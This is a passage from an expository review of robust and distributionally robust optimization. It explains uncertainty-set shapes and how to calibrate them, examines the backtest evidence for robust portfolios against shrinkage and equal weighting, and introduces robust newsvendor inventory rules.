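- DRO: L × (distance from the ambiguity set to the new distribution) + a penalty that grows with the radius.

L bounds how fast the cost can change with u. A larger radius brings the set closer to the new distribution, or includes it, but increases the penalty.

The bound does not show that DRO does better than SAA under shift. The penalty is the most that any shift within the radius could raise the expected cost of the decision that was best under the old distribution. With a large sample, the SAA decision is close to that one, so nearly the same limit applies to it. In one of the paper's examples, the cost is |1 − xu| and u equals 1 in all the data. SAA and DRO both choose x = 1, for every DRO radius below 1, so their real costs are identical after any shift. Their bounds still differ. The DRO bound is the larger of the shift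 and the radius, so it is never lower than the SAA bound.

Li and colleagues also compare DRO with *robust satisficing*, in which the user sets a tolerable cost instead of a radius. The method picks the decision whose expected cost rises above that level most slowly as the distribution moves away from the data. DRO has the better bound if the user knows how large the shift will be but not its direction, while robust satisficing can have the better bound if the user knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. They note that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible from the original data alone, so a user who wants protection has to supply some knowledge of what is likely to change.

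## Choosing which cases to guard against, and how large a set

A user puts this knowledge into the set. The set's shape determines which kinds of error it covers, and its size determines how large those errors can be. Boxes, ellipsoids and budget sets are common choices for sets of parameter values. Other common sets contain probability distributions, which the user limits by their moments (such as the mean and variance), or by their divergence or Wasserstein distance from the data.

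### Sets of parameter values

Suppose a ship must keep its load under a limit b. If xⱼ is the number of crates of type j and aⱼ is the weight of one, the constraint is

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b.

Each weight has an estimate âⱼ and a largest plausible error dⱼ, so aⱼ = âⱼ + dⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ lies between −1 and 1. A robust loading plan must satisfy the constraint for every combination of errors in the set, so it leaves a margin equal to the largest excess weight the set allows. In the last column of the table, the ship carries 100 types of crate, and each type can be at most 1 tonne heavier in total than estimated.

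| Set | Formula | Worst case | Margin | Margin for 100 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | every zⱼ between −1 and 1 | every type is as heavy as possible | Σ dⱼxⱼ | 100 tonnes |
| Ellipsoid | Σ zⱼ² ≤ ρ² | every type is somewhat heavier, and those with the most effect on the load exceed their estimates most | ρ√(Σ dⱼ²xⱼ²) | 10ρ tonnes |
| Budget | as for the box, and the sizes of the zⱼ add up to at most Γ | the Γ most damaging types are as heavy as possible and the rest match their estimates | the Γ largest values of dⱼxⱼ, added up | Γ tonnes |

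The box leaves out only errors larger than dⱼ. Its worst case is usually implausible, because 100 separate estimates are rarely all wrong in the same direction. The ellipsoid leaves out such combinations unless ρ is very large, but if ρ is above 1, it allows a single error to exceed its supposed maximum, so users often combine it with a box. The budget set leaves out any case in which the errors add up to more than Γ.

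### The budget of uncertainty

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed the budget set in 2004. A budget of zero gives the nominal solution and a budget of n gives the box, so Γ measures how much protection the user is buying. They also showed how to choose it. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability that a robust plan violates the constraint is at most

exp(−Γ²/2n).

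Holding this to 1% with 100 types of crate means setting the formula equal to 0.01, which gives Γ = √(2 × 100 × ln 100) ≈ 30. A margin of about 30 tonnes is enough, compared with 100 for full protection, because independent errors mostly cancel out.

The bound is somewhat loose. The symmetric errors that are hardest to guard against always take one extreme or the other, with equal probability. The total of 100 such errors has a standard deviation of 10 tonnes, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. That gives 23.3, and adding 1 because the total moves in steps of 2 gives a budget of about 24. If the errors are spread evenly over their ranges, the standard deviation of the total is 5.8 tonnes and a budget of about 13 is enough.

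The saving grows with the number of coefficients. By the same bound, 10 types of crate need a budget of 9.6, which is almost full protection, while 10,000 types need about 303, or 3% of the full margin.

A budget set can protect the ship without containing the true weights. If every error is at one extreme or the other, the sizes of the 100 errors add up to 100, so a set with a budget of 30 never contains the true weights. The plan still works in at least 99% of cases, because the set only has to allow for the total excess weight. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet (2021) describe a similar gap for a box combined with an ellipsoid. If the errors are independent and bounded with a mean of zero, the probability of a violation is at most exp(−ρ²/2), however many coefficients there are. This bound is much lower than the probability that the coefficients fall outside the set. Keeping the bound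 at 1% requires ρ ≈ 3.03, which again gives a margin of about 30 tonnes for the 100 types.

All of these savings disappear if the errors move together. Suppose rain soaks the cargo, so that every type is as heavy as possible on wet days and as light as possible on dry ones. If half the days are wet, any budget below 100 fails half the time. Even a correlation of only 0.1 between each pair of errors raises the standard deviation of the total from 10 to 33 tonnes. If the total is roughly normal, a budget of 30 then fails about 18% of the time, and limiting failures to 1% requires a budget of about 77. Anyone who relies on the formula should therefore check first whether the errors have common causes.

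### Sets of probability distributions

We can compare the other three shapes using the earlier example of the retailer who loses $40 on each unsold coat and $60 on each missed sale. If past demand was 80, 100 and 120 coats, once each, then ordering 100 coats costs an average of $667 on that data. The table shows what each set adds to this average, where pᵢ is the share of the data at outcome i and qᵢ is that outcome's probability under another distribution Q.

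| Set | Formula | A worst case for an order of 100 | Its average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known moments | Q has mean 100 and standard deviation 16.3, as in the data | demand is 84 or 116, with equal probability | $816 |
| Divergence ball (Kullback–Leibler, radius 0.02) | Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ 0.02 | the probability of 120 rises from 33% to 41%, and that of 100 falls to 25% | $765 |
| Wasserstein ball (radius 10 coats) | distance from Q to the data ≤ 10 | the highest third of demand moves from 120 to 150 | $1,267 |

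Comparing the costs does not show which sets are more cautious, because the radii are in different units and the moment set has no radius.

The moment set leaves out any distribution with a different mean or variance, so it can exclude the true distribution if the estimates are wrong. Delage and Ye addressed this by allowing for errors in the estimated mean and variance. The set still contains many implausible distributions. Kuhn and colleagues give the one that makes large deviations most likely, which puts almost all of the probability exactly at the mean and the rest at two distant points. Under it, a result at least three standard deviations from the mean has a probability of one in nine, compared with about one in 370 under a normal distribution.

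The distributions in the divergence ball differ from the data only in how often past outcomes occur. No radius is large enough to include demand of 150, because the divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to an outcome not in the data. If demand can take any value in a continuous range, the true distribution is never in the ball, so the usual argument for the certificate does not apply. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, use Wasserstein distance for this reason. Some other divergences allow new outcomes, but according to *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023), the worst case then involves only past outcomes and the most costly outcome possible, and a large enough radius puts all of the probability on that most costly outcome.

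The Wasserstein ball does include distributions with demand that the retailer has never seen. It leaves out large lasting changes, since a radius of 10 excludes any distribution with average demand above 110. It also includes some odd cases, such as moving 1% of the probability from 120 to 1,120 coats, which is exactly as bad for the retailer as the case in the table. Esteban-Pérez and Morales warn that guarding against implausible distributions can make decisions more expensive than necessary. They propose dividing the range of outcomes into regions, having an expert rank some of them by probability (for example, high demand as likelier than low), and excluding distributions that contradict the ranking.

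### Worst cases as penalties

In the first table, the robust constraint is the nominal one plus a margin that grows with the size of the set. Many robust problems have this structure, which makes them nominal problems with a penalty. An investor, for example, may have estimated returns μ̂ and believe that the true expected returns μ lie in the ellipsoid

(μ − μ̂)ᵀ Ξ⁻¹ (μ − μ̂) ≤ κ²,

where the matrix Ξ describes how large the estimation errors tend to be and κ is the radius. As Cornuéjols, Elçi and Patil explain in *Addressing Estimation Errors on Expected Asset Returns through Robust Portfolio Optimization*, the portfolio x with the best worst case is the one that maximizes

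μ̂ᵀx − κ√(xᵀΞx).

The first term is the nominal return, and κ scales the penalty. If Ξ treats all assets alike, a large κ pushes the portfolio toward equal weights.

The Wasserstein ball gives a similar result. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, derives it for costs made up of straight-line pieces, with no limits on the unknown:

worst-case expected cost = average cost on the data + radius × steepest slope of the cost in the unknown.

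The fuel firm from the previous section shows how this affects a decision. Its cost is ½(x − 1)² + (2 − x)u, which rises by 2 − x for each unit increase in the price change u. With radius r, the firm minimizes

½(x − 1)² + (2 − x)ū + r(2 − x),

and the solution is x = 1 + ū + r. The firm that stored 0.1 more than the SAA firm was therefore solving a Wasserstein problem with a radius of 0.1. For the coat retailer, the steepest slope is $60 whatever the order, which explains why DRO and SAA choose the same order when demand has no known limits.

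In these problems the radius is a regularization weight, and the user can tune it like any other. The set still gives the user a reason to choose one penalty over another. For example, an investor who knows which estimates are poor can build that into Ξ. But if demand can't exceed a known maximum, or the cost is a sharply curved function of the unknown, the worst case may be more complicated than a radius times a simple penalty.

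### Setting the radius

One way to set the radius is to make the set a 95% confidence region for the true distribution, as Bertsimas and colleagues do with their statistical test. A general formula gives the radius for Wasserstein balls, but a small radius requires a lot of data when many quantities are uncertain. With m uncertain quantities (m > 2) and N observations, the radius shrinks like N^(−1/m), so halving it with ten quantities takes 1,024 times as much data.

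Guo tested a more precise method, which predicts the required radius from features of the problem and then adds a correction based on how far the predictions fell short in other problems with known answers. In 25,000 simulated inventory problems, the resulting sets contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.1% for sets built around the data with a bootstrapped radius. But the orders were worse, with an average optimality gap of 1.22 instead of 0.68. This was because Guo's sets were centred on a fitted model of demand instead of on the data. The radius didn't cause the difference, since a much larger fixed radius gave the same gap. In 4,000 simulated portfolio problems, coverage, measured approximately, rose from 0% to 95%, but the quality of the portfolios hardly changed. Good coverage is therefore a poor guide to good decisions. The 95.5% coverage in the inventory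 problems was an average, and coverage fell as low as 84% for some combinations of demand pattern and sample size.

A smaller radius may be enough if the user only needs the certificate to hold, because the real cost can stay below the certificate even when the true distribution is outside the set. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius by requiring certificates to hold on at least 90% of validation batches, and ignores average cost.

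Cross-validation evaluates the decisions themselves, so it is the natural choice for a user who cares about average cost or CVaR. But holding out data can make the results much worse. In the portfolio simulations of *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)*, tuning on held-out returns gave a CVaR 0.84 to 1.30 percentage points worse than the best possible radius, while a Bayesian rule that used all the data came within 0.02 to 0.07 points. The Bayesian rule needs a probability model of returns, however, and real returns may not follow it.

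Robust satisficing, which starts from a tolerable cost τ instead of a radius, solves

min k such that E_Q[cost(x, u)] − τ ≤ k × (distance from Q to the data), for every distribution Q.

The number k measures the decision's fragility. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes the same idea as finding the largest uncertainty set for which the target is still achievable. If the fuel firm's data show an average price change of zero, its lowest estimated cost is zero. If it tolerates 0.005 more, it can store up to 1.1 units of fuel. It stores that much, and the decision's fragility falls from 1 to 0.9. A radius of 0.1 produces the same decision, but many managers would find it easier to choose a tolerable cost than a distance between distributions.

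Li, Xu and Zhan show that the two methods match in this way for a whole class of regression problems, with each target corresponding to some radius. In their simulation, the best target and the best radius gave about the same error. Settings within 15% of the best gave errors of up to 0.30 with DRO and 0.125 with satisficing, so the target needed less precise tuning. Both methods beat the non-robust baseline when well tuned, but the test favored them because the true coefficients shrank by a tenth between training and testing, and both methods shrink coefficients.

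*Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites studies in which satisficing generally outperformed robust optimization when cross-validation set both the target for satisficing and the size of the uncertainty set for robust optimization. Where the two methods produce the same range of decisions, any advantage can only come from the tuning. A newer version of satisficing applies the target to the actual result instead of the expected one. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) limits any excess over the target to an amount proportional to the forecast error.

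The user still has to judge how much conditions will change. A practical approach is to compute the worst case at several radii and show the results to someone who knows the problem. A shop manager probably can't judge a Wasserstein radius of 10 coats, but can say whether demand could reach 150 coats in one season out of three.

Choosing the shape also takes judgement, and there are sensible arguments for opposite choices. Cornuéjols and colleagues consider one matrix that allows for larger errors for volatile assets, because their average returns are harder to estimate. They also consider one that allows for smaller errors, which suits investors who believe that risk earns a higher return. They prove that some matrix always brings the robust portfolio close to the true optimum, but the same construction works for almost any portfolio that holds some of every available asset, including bad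 portfolios. A user who picks the shape after seeing the results can therefore justify almost any such portfolio.

### Signs of a badly chosen set

If the set is too small, certificates fail more often than they should. Out of 20 certificates that each hold with 95% probability, one should fail on average. If the certificates were independent, four or more would fail by chance less than 2% of the time. Each certificate bounds the expected cost, which a single result can exceed, so checking it requires the average cost over many uses of the decision.

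A set that is too large produces certificates that never fail but are far above the real costs, and the average cost is higher than with SAA. The decision also stops depending on the data. Esteban-Pérez and Morales, for example, obtained an order of a third of maximum demand whatever they observed. An easy check is to recompute both decisions on a different part of the data. If the SAA decision changes a lot and the robust one hardly changes, the set may be too large.

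The wrong shape is harder to detect, because a decision can be too cautious about some errors and unprotected against others. The ship with a budget of 30 carries a margin that it rarely needs in dry weather and still ends up overloaded in the rain. The sign of a wrong shape is that the large losses share something the set leaves out, such as a cause or an outcome missing from the data. Enlarging the set is then an inefficient remedy, and with a Kullback–Leibler ball it can't work if the problem is a missing outcome. Adding the missing direction is better. If the set includes rain as a cause that affects all the weights, the plan can favour crates that absorb less water. *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) chooses the directions first and calibrates the radius afterwards.

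## The record in portfolio selection

In mean-variance selection, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, an investor estimates the expected return of each asset and how the returns vary together, and then chooses the portfolio that maximizes

μ̂ᵀx − (λ/2) xᵀΣx.

Here x lists the share of money in each asset, μ̂ lists the estimated returns, Σ is the covariance matrix of returns, and λ measures the investor's aversion to risk. The method is highly prone to the optimizer's curse because a tiny difference between two estimates can lead to a very large bet.

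An investor with λ = 2 divides her money between two similar funds, each with a volatility of 20% a year and a correlation of 0.95 between them. Their estimated returns are 6% and 5%. She puts 175% of her money into the first fund and raises the extra 75% by selling the second short (selling borrowed shares). If the two estimates were swapped, her positions would be too. But with five years of data, the standard error of the difference between the funds' average returns is 2.8 percentage points, so a gap of 1 point is almost no evidence of which fund has the higher expected return.

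Yin, Perchet and Soupé (2019), in *A practical guide to robust portfolio optimization*, trace the problem to highly correlated assets, which make the solution very sensitive to the estimated returns. They cite earlier findings that errors in expected returns matter about ten times as much as errors in the covariance matrix. Most robust models therefore guard against errors in expected returns alone. Subtracting the ellipsoid penalty from the previous section, the robust investor maximizes

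μ̂ᵀx − κ√(xᵀΞx) − (λ/2) xᵀΣx,

where κ is the radius and Ξ describes the estimation errors.

### Is the robust portfolio just shrinkage?

Scherer (2007) made the best-known criticism of this model in *Can robust portfolio optimisation help to build better portfolios?* If the investor estimates expected returns by averaging T years of past returns, the errors have covariance matrix Σ/T, which is the natural choice for Ξ. Scherer showed that, with this choice, the robust portfolio is a weighted average of the nominal portfolio and the *minimum-variance portfolio*, which has the lowest variance of any portfolio and ignores expected returns.

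The nominal portfolio satisfies

μ̂ − ν1 = λΣx,

where 1 is a vector of ones and the number ν makes the shares add up to 100%. With the penalty, the condition becomes

μ̂ − ν1 = (λ + κ/(σ√T)) Σx,

where σ is the volatility of the robust portfolio. This is the nominal condition with a higher aversion to risk. The share of the minimum-variance portfolio in the mixture is

(κ/√T) / (λσ + κ/√T).

In the example, a 95% confidence region for two returns has κ = 2.45, and the minimum-variance portfolio splits the money equally. The formula gives that portfolio a share of 73%, so the robust investor puts 83% into the first fund and 17% into the second, which is much more sensible than 175% and −75%. But a nominal investor with λ = 7.5 would hold the same portfolio without any worst-case reasoning.

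Bayes–Stein estimation, a standard form of Bayesian shrinkage, also moves the portfolio toward the minimum-variance one. Scherer's chapter *Robust Portfolio Optimisation and Estimation Error* concludes that robust optimization offers "no marginal value" over Bayesian shrinkage. It adds that the amount of shrinkage in robust optimization is hard to control, and that results depend largely on the radius of the uncertainty set, which nobody knows how to choose.

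Yin and colleagues reply by choosing another ellipsoid. They recommend a diagonal Ξ, which contains the variances of the assets but no covariances. The condition for the best portfolio is then

μ̂ − ν1 = (λΣ + cΞ)x, with c = κ/√(xᵀΞx).

Adding cΞ raises the variances but doesn't change the covariances, so the optimizer treats the assets as less correlated than they are. With the same κ and the variances again divided by T, the investor in the example splits the portfolio 52% to 48%.

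This escapes Scherer's equivalence, since the result is no longer a mixture of the two portfolios. However, a diagonal matrix describes the errors less accurately, because the average returns of correlated funds have correlated errors. Yin and colleagues defend it by arguing that the uncertainty set should make the optimization behave well, which is a reasonable aim but has little to do with guarding against plausible worst cases. The result is still a nominal portfolio with an adjusted covariance matrix, which is a form of regularization.

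Their argument against the box set is weaker. A box penalizes every holding in proportion to its maximum error, as with the ship's load, but a mistake in their derivation leads them to write that it penalizes only the largest holding. A better objection is that, for an investor who can't sell short, the box only subtracts a fixed amount from each estimated return, which does nothing to spread the money across assets.

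Bayesian shrinkage is also not a very demanding benchmark. Herold and Maurer (2006) note that some earlier studies found it better than ordinary mean-variance selection, while others could not confirm this. There is better support for the general idea of choosing a portfolio between the mean-variance and minimum-variance portfolios. Lassance and Martín-Utrera balance average out-of-sample performance against its variability and find that neither is the most robust by this measure.

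### Tests against nominal portfolios

Santos (2010), in *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Robust Portfolio Optimization*, found that robust portfolios had higher Sharpe ratios and less trading than mean-variance portfolios in simulated data. The robust portfolios did about as well as minimum-variance portfolios, as one would expect from Scherer's argument. On market data, the differences in risk-adjusted performance were not statistically significant, although the robust holdings were steadier over time. Yin and colleagues cite this study as showing that robust optimization outperforms, but it showed this only in the simulations.

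Guastaroba, Mitra and Speranza obtained a similar result in 2011 for portfolios that minimize CVaR. *Robust optimization approaches for portfolio selection* (Georgantas, Doumpos and Zopounidis, 2021) reports that they compared two robust versions with the nominal one on London shares from 1995 to 2005 and found similar performance on all five measures, including average return, standard deviation and a ratio of return to downside risk.

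*Robust equity portfolio performance* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2017) reports results that look much better for robust methods. Kim and colleagues divided the US stock market into 49 industries and rebalanced portfolios of these every month from 1980 to 2014, using the previous 12 or 24 months of daily returns. The table compares the least risky of their three mean-variance portfolios with robust portfolios that have the same λ, using the 12-month window. They did not deduct trading costs, so the last two columns estimate the effect of costs of 0.1% and 0.5% of the value traded, assuming that volatility stays the same.

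| Portfolio | Annual return | Average loss in worst 5% of months | Traded per month | Sharpe ratio, no costs | Costs of 0.1% | Costs of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 11.8% | 10.1% | – | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Equal weights | 12.7% | 10.6% | 3% | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Minimum variance | 10.6% | 7.2% | 111% | 0.49 | 0.38 | −0.09 |
| Nominal mean-variance | 25.7% | 15.1% | 457% | 0.77 | 0.56 | −0.28 |
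| Robust, box | 13.2% | 8.7% | 46% | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Robust, ellipsoid with covariances | 16.2% | 9.0% | 195% | 0.76 | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Robust, diagonal ellipsoid | 13.5% | 8.3% | 35% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The robust portfolios lost far less in bad months than the nominal one, but mainly because they took less risk. An investor with half her money in the nominal portfolio and half in Treasury bills would have lost about 7.5% in the worst months, less than any of the robust portfolios, and her Sharpe ratio would still have been 0.77. So before costs, she could have had the protection that the worst-case method provided while giving up less return.

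Trading costs reverse this. The nominal portfolio traded more than four times its value every month, so costs of 0.5% would have consumed more than its entire return. The diagonal ellipsoid has the highest Sharpe ratio in the last two columns, but at 0.5% it leads equal weights by 0.04, and the standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over 35 years is about 0.17. The difference between two portfolios that rise and fall together has a smaller standard error, but 0.04 is still a small lead.

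The minimum-variance portfolio usually had smaller losses than the robust ones. In yearly comparisons, the robust portfolios' average loss in the worst 5% of cases was 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points larger. The exception was 2008–2009, when the two diagonal portfolios that Kim and colleagues could compute lost about 12% in the worst months, against 15% for minimum variance and 17% for the index. But the worst 5% of 24 months is little more than one month. Over the full two years, the diagonal portfolios lost 17% to 18%, about the same as minimum variance and slightly more than equal weights.

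### Two versions of one comparison

In the master's thesis *Robust Optimization Approaches for Portfolio Selection* (2018, made public in 2020), Georgantas tested several robust models on the same data, covering S&P 500 stocks from 2005 to 2016. Each model chose a portfolio using data from the previous 250 trading days, held it for 63 days and repeated the process, which gave 44 test quarters. In a journal article, Georgantas and colleagues repeated the exercise with 30 stocks from the Dow Jones index and extended it to mid-2020, which gave 58 quarters.

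Both versions cover mean-variance selection, CVaR and the *Omega ratio*, which compares average gains above a threshold with average losses below it. The robust CVaR and Omega models split the past year into four quarters and optimize for the worst quarter or mixture of quarters. The table gives out-of-sample Sharpe ratios for daily returns. The ranges in the last two columns cover three ways of matching portfolios by return or risk.

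| Model | S&P 500 stocks: nominal | S&P 500 stocks: robust | Dow stocks: nominal | Dow stocks: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance, box | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.072–0.081 | 0.061–0.067 |
| Mean-variance, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.088 | 0.072–0.081 | 0.087–0.094 |
| CVaR | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.072–0.080 | 0.083–0.090 |
| Omega ratio | 0.069 | 0.060 | 0.067 | 0.082 |

The ellipsoid did well in both versions. In the thesis, it also reduced the average loss on the worst 5% of days from 2.3% to 1.6% and more than halved trading. Its Sharpe ratio dropped less out of sample too, from 0.127 on the data used to choose the portfolios to 0.088. The nominal model had a ratio of 0.212 on that data, over three times its out-of-sample ratio. The box set's ratio fell the most, from 0.403 to 0.066.

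The thesis does not test whether the differences are significant. Over 2,772 test days, the standard error of a daily Sharpe ratio is about 0.019, so the ellipsoid's lead of 0.023 is encouraging but not conclusive. The robust Omega model trails the nominal one by 0.009, which could easily be chance, and in the journal version it leads, though not significantly. Together, the two results give no reason to prefer either model.

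Another robust model in the thesis guards against errors in both expected returns and covariances. It held an average of 363 stocks in nearly equal amounts, so it is a rough proxy for equal weighting. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.070, higher than nominal mean-variance selection's but lower than the ellipsoidal model's.

#### Did the sets contain the realized returns?

Georgantas also checked the uncertainty sets against the average returns in each following quarter. These fell inside the box about 95% of the time and inside the ellipsoid about 66%. The two figures measure different things. The box figure appears to be an average over individual stocks, each with its own interval, so it is a poor guide to how often all the stocks were inside at once. The ellipsoid is tested against the whole list of returns together, and 66% corresponds to 29 of the 44 quarters.

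Even the 95% is higher than expected. The thesis describes intervals that extend 1.96 standard errors either side of a stock's average return over 250 days. The average over the next 63 days is noisy too, so the gap between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 2.2 of those standard errors. If the stock's daily returns are independent and its true mean doesn't change, the next average should land inside the interval only about 62% of the time. The sets in the experiment were probably wider than the thesis describes, so these figures are weak evidence about how well such sets work.

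If they are roughly right, they support the conclusion from Guo's simulations that coverage is a poor guide to good decisions. The ellipsoid had the highest Sharpe ratio in the thesis even though it failed to cover a third of the quarters. The box had better coverage but did no better than the nominal portfolio. The journal version does not repeat the check.

#### What the journal version adds

In significance tests by Georgantas and colleagues, the ellipsoid and worst-case CVaR models had significantly higher Sharpe ratios than their nominal versions, while the box model did significantly worse. However, the tests compare several portfolios from each quarter, and these are not independent because they were chosen from the same data and held over the same days, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

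For a stock with a daily volatility of 1.8%, the box penalty is about seven times as large as the variance term, so the problem is almost linear. A linear problem with one return target and one budget constraint has a solution with at most two stocks. This helps explain why the box portfolios, which were meant to be more cautious, held 2.5 stocks on average and were the least diversified in the study.

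The ellipsoid has the opposite problem. Its matrix contains the variances of daily returns, not divided by the number of days, so the penalty is more than a hundred times the variance term at the usual confidence levels. Correlations therefore have almost no effect on the portfolio, which is spread over 20 or more stocks, with less money in the volatile ones. This works well in normal times. In the eight crisis quarters (the financial crisis and early 2020), the ellipsoid portfolios had significantly higher volatility than the nominal ones, and their average loss on the worst 5% of days was 0.31 percentage points larger. The small weight on correlations is a likely cause, since stocks tend to fall together in a crisis.

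Worst-case CVaR performed better. Its advantage over nominal CVaR grew in the crisis quarters, when its average loss on the worst days was 0.11 points smaller than nominal CVaR's. This is the most direct evidence in either version that planning for the worst recent quarter helps in bad times, though it comes from only two crises.

The plain minimum-variance portfolio is the strongest competitor to all of these models. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.090, about the same as that of the best robust portfolios, and it lost 1.7% on the worst days, compared with 2.1% to 2.2% for the ellipsoid and worst-case CVaR portfolios.

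The article also uses the companies that were in the Dow at the end of 2020. Choosing survivors makes every method look better, but it probably affects the comparisons between methods less.

### The equal-weight benchmark

An investor can avoid estimation error by dividing her money equally among N assets, a rule known as 1/N. In an influential 2009 paper, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal showed that optimized portfolios rarely beat 1/N on new data. In *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (2024), Gelmini and Uberti repeated the study with data up to 2023. They used six datasets of 3 to 24 assets, deducted trading costs of 0.5%, and re-estimated the portfolios every month from the previous 60 or 120 months of data.

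No strategy beat 1/N consistently. With 120-month windows, the original strategies had significantly higher Sharpe ratios than 1/N in 19 of 72 comparisons, up from 5 in the 2009 paper. Gelmini and Uberti suggest that higher market volatility explains the increase.

They tested the two portfolios that matter most to Scherer's argument, though not a worst-case model. Bayes–Stein and minimum-variance portfolios each beat 1/N in two of the six datasets. On US industries, the Bayes–Stein portfolio traded about 120 times its value every month and had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.07, against 0.22 for 1/N. When the estimation window grew with the data, Bayes–Stein beat 1/N in four datasets. If robust portfolios behave like shrunken ones, they should also struggle to beat 1/N when data are limited.

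Direct comparisons give mixed results. Kim and colleagues' robust portfolios beat equal weights before costs. *Robust MCVaR Portfolio Optimization with Ellipsoidal Support* (2025) covers six markets. Its robust portfolios mostly had higher average returns than the nominal ones, but they did not always beat equal weights. On Dow stocks, the robust portfolios earned 0.22% to 0.28% a week, the nominal portfolios 0.17% to 0.25%, and equal weights 0.25%. On Brazilian stocks, the robust portfolios earned 0.22% a week, the nominal portfolios 0.03% to 0.16%, and equal weights 0.26%.

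*Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* favors the simple rules more clearly. In a backtest with 25 stocks and 60 months of data, 1/N and two standard shrinkage methods had higher Sharpe ratios than portfolios based on a Wasserstein ball. One shrinkage method adjusts the expected returns and the other adjusts the covariance matrix. The ranking stayed the same after costs of 0.05% and 0.20%.

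If the uncertainty set treats all assets alike, a large radius pushes the portfolio toward equal weights, so a robust investor who knew the best radius could always do at least nearly as well as 1/N. When she does clearly worse, it is usually because her radius was too small, which is the calibration problem Scherer raised.

### Wasserstein portfolios and recent backtests

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 find that some radius works well, but they identify it after seeing the results. *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) tried radii from 0.0001 to 1 on S&P 500 stocks. The best was 0.01, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.11, which is the most an investor choosing among these radii in advance could have achieved. The portfolio with that radius remained the best of the rebalanced portfolios after trading costs of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. These costs reduced performance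 most at small radii, where the portfolio changes more, so the benefit of lower trading that Kim and colleagues found also appears with Wasserstein sets.

The same caution applies to *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026), which used data on exchange-traded funds from July 2020 to October 2025 and chose the settings with the best overall performance. The paper's new method had the highest Sharpe ratio in seven of nine tests, and Wasserstein DRO was the strongest of the existing methods.

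*Portfolio Selection by Joint Estimation-Robustness Optimization with the Return and Risk Constraints* (2026) found that, on S&P 500 data, an uncertainty set smaller than 0.003 led to more risk than the investor's target allowed, and one larger than 0.047 led to a return below the target. The acceptable range is wide, with an upper end over 15 times its lower end, but it depends on the data and the targets, and the paper notes that there is no uniform rule for finding it.

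*Sparsity Regularized and Robust Mean Variance Portfolio Selection Under Ellipsoidal Uncertainty* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. It compares a regularized model that limits the number of assets with a robust version of the same model that adds an ellipsoidal uncertainty set. The data are 100 portfolios of US stocks grouped by company size and value, with 215 rebalancing dates. The robust version had higher Sharpe ratios and average returns in most settings, although the paper does not claim that it is better in general. This suggests that robustness can help when added to one kind of regularization, but limiting the number of assets does little to address errors in the estimated returns of the assets that remain.

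Results from crises are harder to interpret. *Scenario-based Regularization* backtested portfolios of 23 assets under changed conditions, taking its adverse scenarios from 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and testing on 2022, when inflation and the war in Ukraine troubled markets. At the strictest threshold for what counted as adverse, the best version of its method had about the same average cost as the best Wasserstein portfolio. Both figures are best cases, because they come from the settings that did best in the test.

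In *Smart Predict--then--Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets* (2026), a robust strategy and a non-robust one that accounted for trading fees followed almost the same path through the crash of early 2020. Penalizing trades may therefore have much the same effect as guarding against bad estimates. Reduced trading is a simpler explanation for some of the benefits of robust portfolios, since much of their advantage in Kim and colleagues' data depends on it.

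None of these results comes from a fund investing real money. Yin and colleagues, who work at BNP Paribas Asset Management, recommend robust optimization for multi-asset funds and automated investment advice, but they support it with two worked examples and no fund results. Unlike a backtest, a real fund moves prices when it trades, and its managers may abandon a cautious portfolio if it lags a rising market for a few years.

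## The record in inventory management

An inventory problem can be as small as one order for one product. It then involves much less estimation error than a portfolio of several hundred shares, so a robust method has less to correct. The robust order is often close to the ordinary one, and sometimes identical. Robustness makes more difference in problems with many periods or shops, but almost all the evidence on these comes from simulations.

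### One order before uncertain demand

In the *newsvendor problem*, a shop orders a quantity q before it learns the demand D, and throws away whatever it can't sell. If the price is p and each unit costs c, the profit is

p × min(q, D) − c × q.

An extra unit always costs c but brings in p only if someone buys it. The shop should therefore keep adding units until the chance of selling the next one falls to c/p. This rule goes back to a 1951 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak. The shop has to know the whole distribution of demand to apply it.

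Herbert Scarf's 1958 version requires only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. For each possible order, Scarf found the lowest expected profit that any distribution with that mean and standard deviation could produce, and then chose the order for which this figure is highest. The result is *Scarf's rule*:

q = μ + (σ/2) × (1 − 2a) / √(a(1 − a)), where a = c/p.

The table compares Scarf's order with the best order for normally distributed demand, when the price is $100, mean demand is 100 and the standard deviation is 30. In the last two columns, Scarf's order comes first and the normal order second.

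| Unit cost | Scarf's order | Normal order | Expected profit if demand is normal | Lowest expected profit for any demand with this mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 161.9 | 149.3 | $9,169 / $9,191 | $8,846 / $8,833 |
| $20 | 122.5 | 125.2 | $7,156 / $7,160 | $6,800 / $6,797 |
| $95 | 0 | 50.7 | $0 / $191 | $0 / −$165 |

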